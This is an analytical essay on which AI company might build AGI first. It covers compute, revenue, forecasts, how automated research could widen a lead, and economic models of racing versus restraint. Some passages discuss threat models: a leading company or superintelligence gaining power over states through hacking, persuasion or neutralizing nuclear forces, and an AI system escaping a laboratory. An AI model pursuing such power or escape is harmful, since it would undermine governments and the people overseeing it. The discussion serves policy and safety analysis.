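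Google can still outbuild them both. Epoch AI estimates that it has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Its chip partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million more in the third quarter of 2026. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but it could keep more of them if it decided that building AGI first mattered more than the rental income.

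Chinese companies are much further behind in hardware than in benchmark scores. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's in Tennessee. A chip shortage matters less when a company is copying methods that others have already found, but it would matter more if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems that do research.

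### Money and staff

*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI earned $10 billion, and that both were growing by about 50 percent a quarter. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, though the two companies use different accounting. Anthropic also raised $107 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much revenue from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

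Pejic concludes that the race is now between Anthropic and Google because OpenAI will struggle to raise enough money. Eight days earlier, Parekh also saw a race between two companies, but named Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic is right that Google can pay for its research out of other profits, but OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon, since investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in its last private round. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast frontier companies add computers.

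Staff are harder to compare, since a few exceptional researchers may be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, rated Anthropic's staff the best in January 2026 for their talent, commitment and low turnover. It ranked OpenAI second, citing a "massive talent exodus", and questioned whether Google's many great researchers were motivated enough. This is one forecaster's opinion, and it is nearly a year old.

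### Progress in automating research

A company that automates its research first may not need the best public model or the most chips. The next section considers whether automating first would turn a short lead into a long one. There is some evidence of which company is closest to doing it.

OpenAI has not published an equivalent of Anthropic's index, which measures how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Greater use of agents doesn't necessarily lead to a proportional increase in discoveries, though, and neither measure shows which company's research has sped up more. In January FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first on automation, OpenAI second and Google third. It found Google's slow adoption of coding agents odd for a company with such good programming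 tools.

Neither of the two leaders has a model that can simply replace its staff. In November Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In July it had found little sign that models get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. Hassabis would count that as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

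### Forecasts of who will lead

In January, FutureSearch forecast which company would have the best AI systems at the end of 2026, but didn't give probabilities. It ranked five companies on each of five factors: model quality, data, computing power, talent and research automation. Google had the best average rank at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The forecaster still picked Anthropic because he thought talent and research automation mattered most, and he put Google and OpenAI in a tie for second.

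The choice of Anthropic has held up fairly well, but the average ranks depend heavily on the estimates of computing power. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth on computing power, partly by extrapolating from their building plans. Using Epoch's later estimates for December 2025 instead moves OpenAI up to first, Google down to second and Anthropic up to third. The three companies then tie with an average rank of 2.2.

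Forecasts like this predict who will top a leaderboard. If the lead keeps changing as often as it did up to July 2026, it will change about 14 more times in the next two years, so leading this December is only a modest advantage for anyone trying to build AGI in 2028 or 2030. Bets on announcements are even less informative. The Kalshi contract on whether a company will declare AGI depends as much on what Altman or Hassabis is willing to call AGI as on what their models can do.

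FutureSearch also forecast when six well-funded new laboratories would have a frontier model, meaning one in the top five on a recognized index or one that experts credibly judge to be as good. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives these dates:

| Laboratory | Best-known founder | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
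| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Of these six companies, Safe Superintelligence has the earliest date, with about $8 billion and some 50 people. FutureSearch expects Anthropic or OpenAI to build superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious". That is plausible if today's methods lead to AGI. But LeCun and Silver founded their companies because they think other methods are needed. If they are right, their companies could make a breakthrough long before they appear on an index designed for language models, as FutureSearch acknowledges about LeCun's. A surprise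 winner is most likely to come from a group like this, though each company's chance is small.

### Forecasts of who will build AGI

Metaculus forecasters, whose question is about AGI itself, favor Alphabet over Anthropic and OpenAI. Their ranking differs from the current scores, but they expect AGI around 2030, which gives Google four years to use its chips, data and profits. Google's work on robots should also help it meet their definition of AGI, which includes assembling a model car. Manifold bettors, whose question leaves out physical work, put OpenAI and Microsoft ahead of Google.

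The US government could also take charge before anyone builds AGI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States built one by 2035. Their average was 34 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent.

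A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. A law letting the president halt a dangerous training run would not be enough. The participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor, at 9 percent. They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalizing a company partway through, and 3 percent to legally compelling a company to do the work.

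The workshop's organizers showed the participants 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the advances in AI, so the answer depends a good deal on which of these groups AGI belongs to. On average, the policy experts put the chance of a government project at 40 percent and the forecasters put it at 28 percent, and three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. With 11 participants and such a wide range of estimates, the workshop mainly shows that informed people don't think a government project can be ruled out. Metaculus put the chance at 13 percent around the same time, but for a differently worded question.

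A government project wouldn't necessarily change which engineers build AGI first. In the two most likely versions, the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would still do much of the work, but their chief executives would no longer decide when to stop.

### A ranking

As a rough judgment, Anthropic and OpenAI each have about a one-in-three chance of building AGI first. Anthropic is very slightly ahead because of its faster growth and stronger finances, though OpenAI's unreleased model could already outweigh those advantages. Google is third, with perhaps a one-in-five chance. xAI, Meta, the Chinese companies and the new laboratories together have about a one-in-seven chance.

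These odds include cases where a company builds AGI under government control, and they depend heavily on the date and the definition. If AGI means automated AI research and arrives in 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI should be stronger favorites. If AGI has to include skilled physical work, or takes until the 2030s, Google could well be the favorite, and the present tie at 174 would be very weak evidence of who will build it first.

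## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

A typical top model now stays ahead for about seven weeks, which gives its company little power over others. Many people expect this to change when AI systems take over AI research. The first company to automate its research would speed up while its rivals continued at the old pace, and by the time they automated theirs, it would be much further ahead.

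### How the same lead becomes a wider gap

If a company is L months ahead and capability doubles every T months, then:

capability gap = 2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead is three doublings, and the leader is 8 times as capable.

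| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

The most convenient unit for "eight times as capable" is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. By that measure, the leader's model could do a job that takes a person eight days when the follower's could only do a one-day job. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024, time horizons take slightly more than four months to double, if Epoch's old conversion to time horizons still holds. A three-month lead would then make the leader's time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the follower's, or 2.6 times as long if progress went twice as fast. For a seven-week lead to become an eightfold gap, time horizons would have to double about every 16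 days.

This arithmetic assumes that the follower speeds up when it reaches the capability at which the leader automated, but it might speed up before or after that point. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its doubling time falls from six months to one month on the day it automates.

| When the follower automates | Gap from then on | Lead from then on |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 1.4 times | Two weeks |
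| Three months later, at the same capability | 8 times | Three months |
| Six months later | 45 times | Five and a half months |

The two might automate their research on the same day if the leader sold its research agents to everybody. The follower would still be 1.4 times behind, but that would be only two weeks of progress at the new pace. A follower that takes six months to automate, perhaps because it is short of chips or its managers don't trust the agents, ends up 45 times behind. Copying can close most of this gap. If the follower gets hold of a model the leader finished a month ago, it is only one doubling behind, however late it automated.

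The gap also closes if the leader reaches a limit. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes an example in which AI makes research 100 times as fast. The cost of training a model of a given ability, which had been halving every year, now halves every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before the improvements run out. A follower three months behind would reach the same limit three months later and catch up, so the lead would matter only if the leader did something irreversible in the meantime.

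If each improvement makes the next one easier, the gap keeps growing. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes two months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If a follower starts three months after the leader, it is behind by a factor of 3 at its start, by a factor of about 9 four months later, and by a factor of 74 two months after that. Ten months after the leader starts, the formula gives infinitely many doublings, so something would have to stop the process before then.

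Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, more of that work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step is doubtful because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A company with a million agents and last year's data centers might produce ideas much faster than it could test them. The evidence published in November made Davidson think runaway acceleration more likely than he had before, but he writes that it "could still go either way".

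### Has research already sped up?

AI has probably sped up AI development at Anthropic. A team from METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal test results, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. But the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

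Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the details METR's team found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could use what it knows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

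A speed-up at Anthropic widens its lead only if its rivals don't get the same one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If automation had caused a second doubling, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, which it is not. Anthropic may instead have been late to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In that case, OpenAI would have had the faster pace mostly to itself for about a year, and Anthropic still caught up.

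METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, so it may have good grounds for crediting AI. Still, this is the best recent example of one company speeding up first, and its advantage didn't last.

OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Its November chart gives the pretraining loss of 13 models, which is their prediction error before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A three-month lead used to mean a loss about 0.006 lower, and now means one 0.039 lower. If OpenAI's rivals have not sped up similarly, they are falling behind quickly.

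OpenAI's burst of progress may have little to do with automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the burst should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. He adds that OpenAI measured this on only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

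Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader capability scores don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggested on December 5 that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but this is only a hypothesis.

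Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve too. Readers can use these curves to see whether each company is speeding up or slowing down, but not whether one is increasing its lead over the others, because each tests on its own data.

### What the agents can and can't do

Fully automated research would need agents that can work for weeks without help and learn from failed experiments. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported mixed results. In a programming test it developed with METR, models worked alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56 percent. But models showed little sign of learning from experience in its board-game test.

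If agents can't learn from their own failed experiments, people will have to work out the lessons for them, and a company that is behind can make up for weaker agents with better researchers. But neither of Epoch's tests involved AI research, and newer models may do better, so the results don't show which company will automate AI research first.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up. Researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other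 bottlenecks.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the definition is fairly modest. FutureSearch gave the intern a 43 percent chance of meeting a stricter standard that requires autonomy. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon hasn't reached either of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. Google may automate research later than OpenAI, which would widen the gap, or it may only have set its thresholds higher.

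### What closes the gap

Published ideas have narrowed the gap between AI developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best openly available recipe and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient over that period, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only public recipes and data got a 44-fold improvement in efficiency.

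In a commercial example from SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Every major laboratory was also publishing research on having models reason for longer by mid-2024, before OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September.

Companies are more secretive now, as Anthropic's redactions show, but they sometimes publish information for safety's sake. Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

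Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, including knowledge of which expensive experiments failed. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic already knew how to train a large language model. Automation could slow this spread of knowledge. If AI agents come up with most of the ideas and run most of the experiments, a departing employee will know a smaller share of the company's research.

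Competitors can't distill a model that its developer keeps for its own research, so a leader could protect its lead just by not releasing its best model. Anthropic's current pause on releases, whatever its purpose, has some of the same effect.

A thief can take a model that its developer has never released. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's newest model, Agent-2, in February 2027, one month after it first appears in the story. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing the previous model, Agent-1, would have raised China's research speed by almost 50 percent. A thief avoids the failed experiments that went into developing a model but still needs chips to run it.

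Limited computing power holds back leaders and followers alike. A leader can't turn more agents into more progress if they are all waiting for the same chips, and Google, which owns more chips than anyone, could run more agents than a smaller company that automated its research a little earlier. But a shortage of chips can also make copying a leader's methods less useful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help much only in very large training runs. In a hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods would probably do little to slow automated research. But a follower that couldn't afford the large run would gain much less from them, even if it knew how they worked.

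Finally, governments can slow the leader or help the follower. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government helps the follower by merging its companies' research and giving the combined project almost half the country's AI chips. The American president considers nationalizing the leading company but settles for stricter security requirements, which come too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2.

Most of these forces take time to work. A paper may appear six months after the discovery, and a new hire may need several months to be useful. A six-month delay leaves a follower one doubling behind if capability doubles every six months, but six doublings behind if it doubles every month. At that faster pace, reading papers would no longer keep anyone close. Theft and government orders to share a model work faster, so they would probably matter most during very rapid progress.

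### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could outrun the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, built by a small team, might improve itself fast enough to leave everybody else behind, perhaps within weeks. He pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, but only humans have gone to the moon. Fairly small changes in design can apparently produce enormous changes in ability, and an AI that understood its own design could make such changes deliberately, then use its new ability to find more.

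Hanson answered with economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Growth accelerated sharply each time, yet no village or factory took over the world, because innovations came in many small pieces from many places and others bought or copied them. Britain industrialized first and benefited greatly, but its neighbors caught up within a few generations. He expected AI to develop similarly.

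They disagreed mainly about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought that a capable AI would need a huge stock of knowledge, too much for one team to gather, so teams would trade pieces of it. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about design mattered more, and doubted that AIs with different designs could easily swap parts.

Each was partly right. A few general methods did beat decades of attempts to write knowledge into machines by hand, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the models needed much of the internet and billions of dollars of chips, and several companies built similar ones within months of each other. That looks far more like what Hanson expected than like a small team in a basement. Neither prediction has been properly tested, because people still direct the research. The speed-up at Anthropic is the closest thing to a test so far, and Hanson would expect the other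 companies to achieve the same speed-up soon.

### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* combines Yudkowsky's feedback loop with Hanson's crowd of competitors. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain automates more and more of its research, and its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. The AI Futures Project invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and the size of its lead is an assumption. In mid-2026, the best models from DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power.

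The scenario measures acceleration with a "progress multiplier", which counts only better algorithms. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. If computing power grows as before, overall progress therefore doubles in speed. A lead of 3 to 9 months then equals 6 to 18 months of progress at the old pace.

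The lead that AI 2027 assumes fits the gap between the United States and China fairly well, but it is too large for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. When research moves at double speed, a seven-week lead equals only about three months of progress at the old pace. If the companies stay that close, several of them will probably have something like Agent-2 at about the same time, and the people running OpenBrain's real counterpart will have less freedom than OpenBrain's leaders have in the scenario.

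The speeds predicted in *AI 2027* seem to have held up better than the leads, though assessments of the speeds have changed. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted METR's report to mean that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion depends on METR's central estimate, and at the low end of METR's range the scenario is still well ahead of reality.

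### Rival companies and states

An eightfold advantage over other AI companies might be decisive in business. The leader could do the same work with fewer chips, or better work at the same price. It could then take most of the customers and use the revenue to outbid its rivals for researchers and data centers. Those rivals might survive, but they would have little influence on what the leader built next.

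None of this would make the company stronger than a state. A government can cut off the electricity to a data center, arrest the executives or take over the company, and models that write excellent software can't by themselves prevent any of it. To dominate a nuclear power, a company or rival state would also have to neutralize that power's missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe how superintelligence might do this, either by finding and destroying submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat both approaches, even against a superintelligence.

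Either method would need an enormous amount of hardware, which takes much longer to make than software. In a July 2026 article for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho complained that people who expect automated AI research to lead to nanotechnology and other radical technologies often assume that capable enough models will produce them, without working out how hard they are to build. A three-month lead could make a company 8 times as capable as its rivals before it finished its first factory. If the rivals automated their own AI research or stole the company's model during construction, they could start building factories too.

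Hacking and persuasion don't require factories, so they are the most likely way to gain power over a state during a short lead. A company might use them secretly or on behalf of its own government. An AI lead could threaten other states much sooner if a government backed it with soldiers, weapons and factories, but officials would then have a lot of influence over how it was used, whatever the company's chief executive wanted.

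## What models of the race say about one company's choices

Several economists and philosophers have modeled the argument about competition mathematically. Their models can show how much one company's restraint would achieve under given assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. They can't show how dangerous AI is, because the modelers have to assume a level of danger.

### Trading safety for speed

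*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that researchers still use. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

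A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the team's enmity. It is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can still win if it sets its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It then gets a payoff of almost s − Δ, against (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Winning is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader stays ahead only by keeping its own safety down to:

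s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With an enmity of 1, the leader has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster if its lead is 0.1 and a 50 percent chance if its lead is 0.5. The formula does not include the leader's own conscientiousness.

This table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
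|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. Less enmity between teams makes it safer because losing is less of a disaster. More surprisingly, teams that don't know where they stand all choose the same moderate level of safety, but two teams that know they are nearly tied will each keep cutting safety to get ahead.

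At low enmity, however, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the last two rows show. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

Today's race has several features that lead to bad outcomes in this model. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied, and each can see from public benchmarks how close the other is. Musk's dread of a DeepMind victory is an example of high enmity.

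Companies could lower their enmity by agreeing to share the profits of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the companies value those causes as much as their own profits, pledging half would halve their enmity. For two teams that start with an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities, that would cut the risk in the table from 52 to 30 percent. Companies have most to gain from making the pledge when the race is most dangerous. But each has to believe that the winner will pay, and a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be hard to take to court.

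### Splitting the same resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies in a different way. In its model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

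When enough companies are racing to build AGI, each keeps going even if it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In a catastrophe every company loses 30, and otherwise the winner gains 10. Even the winner then loses 10 on average, so no company should want AGI built. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out loses 15 on average, while one that joins with an even chance of winning loses 12.5. The company therefore joins, at least if it ignores how much its own entry adds to the danger.

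This may be why some leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that they may support regulation for selfish reasons, since rules for everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation is more charitable than Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture.

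The model also implies that restricting AI chips could make AGI more dangerous. If there are only a few companies, giving each more resources makes AGI safer because they can put more into both speed and safety, but if there are many, it makes AGI less safe. Policymakers would need to know which case they were in, and they can't learn that from the model.

### What one company's restraint achieves

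In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the value of restraint. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A slower company learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but its profits arrive later and a rival may take the market.

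The model measures danger as a total hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount of hazard removed by one more month of delay if all N companies delay together. If only one does, it removes V/N, because each company is responsible for an equal share of the danger. The month costs that company r, because its profits come later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its rivals become more likely to win. It should accept the delay only if V/N is at least as large as these two costs combined. Multiplying through by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

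V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. At 0.075 a month, being a year ahead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize for winning, as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. Gan sets it at 0.5.

The first term, Nr, is then 0.75 percent, and the second, κ(N − 1)π, is 7.5 percent. They add up to about 8.3 percent, so a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, all three companies delay together, so their odds of winning don't change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The threshold then falls to r, or 0.25 percent.

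| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The best common rule is close to a halt. Progress continues under it only because computing power doubles every six months in the model. By the end, 0.06 percent of a company's computers can do more than all of them could at the start. Companies and governments seem unlikely to agree to this rule. They seem more likely to accept a one-year delay, but that leaves the risk at 47 percent.

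If one company alone adopts the 0.06 percent research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. If the company cuts its share only to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent.

A cut of 18 percentage points would still be a major achievement for one chief executive, but most of it comes from removing that company's own share of the risk. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals didn't slow down at all. The company's chance of winning the market would also fall, from one in three to about one in a hundred, and its investors might object.

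Bueno de Mesquita's group finds that rivals should follow a company that holds back if its commitment is credible, which would support Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But in Gan's model, whether they follow depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows down, its rivals' odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, but each may also gain more from another month of speed. With three companies, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. In Gan's main case it is exactly three times, so they don't respond. With four companies, the prize would have to be more than eight times what each keeps.

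### How much of this Gan assumed

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members are more worried than most people in the field. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the rewards for being early would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but it can't be used to predict how fast companies will race.

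Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent, and the common rule cuts the risk from 25 percent to about 4 percent. The gain is much smaller, but still large by ordinary standards. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed speed, so the model no longer works as intended.

In the model, companies race because they want to win the market and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. The share of the added risk that comes from competition for the market depends on which of these causes is removed first. Removing the market prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies first have to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize after that closes only 39 percent of the original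 gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. In the 25 percent case, the average is 44 percent, so competition for the market is no longer the main cause.

The two causes are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does will take more risks for any reward, including the prize.

Gan's results on safety spending depend less on this accounting. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Gan therefore expects September's White House accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it covers safety audits but not speed.

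In Gan's model, publishing everything would work better. If all the companies shared their findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under the common rule. But the model doesn't include foreign competitors or anyone like the unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware whom Sutskever worried about.

### Whether rivals can see each other

The companies in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can make safe.

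If the danger is low enough, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing forever is not stable, because a company does better by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. In between, the companies can settle into both racing or both holding back, and each does best by matching what it expects its rival to do.

In one example from this middle range, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the company ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed. If the rival holds back too, slowing down was the right choice. Which of these happens depends entirely on what the two companies expect of each other.

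A chief executive can matter more in this model than in Gan's, because a leader who convinces a rival that restraint will be matched might move both companies from one stable outcome to the other. Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly endorsed Amodei's pacing essay, which could have helped in this way even though the endorsements bound nobody. But the leading company has to let its rival catch up, which is a large concession, and if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader does better by racing.

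The two models also differ on which companies create the danger. In Gan's, each of three companies contributes a third of the risk, so any of them can reduce it by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends only on the most capable company's position, so a company in second place doesn't reduce it by pausing. Gan's assumption seems better for loss of control, since an AI system could also escape from the second-best laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh's is better for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

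Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety knowledge grows half as fast as a company can develop AI at full speed, and each company sees its rival's models only on release, four months after they are built. A company that secretly races for those four months gains two months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. Four months is realistic, since Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about that long before releasing them widely. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle range, holding back is stable only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on models before release.

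Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make a team cut corners. When companies can respond to each other over months, the same knowledge also lets them check that a rival is keeping its side of the bargain. AI companies do respond over months, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, at least until automated research makes the final stage too fast for anyone to react.

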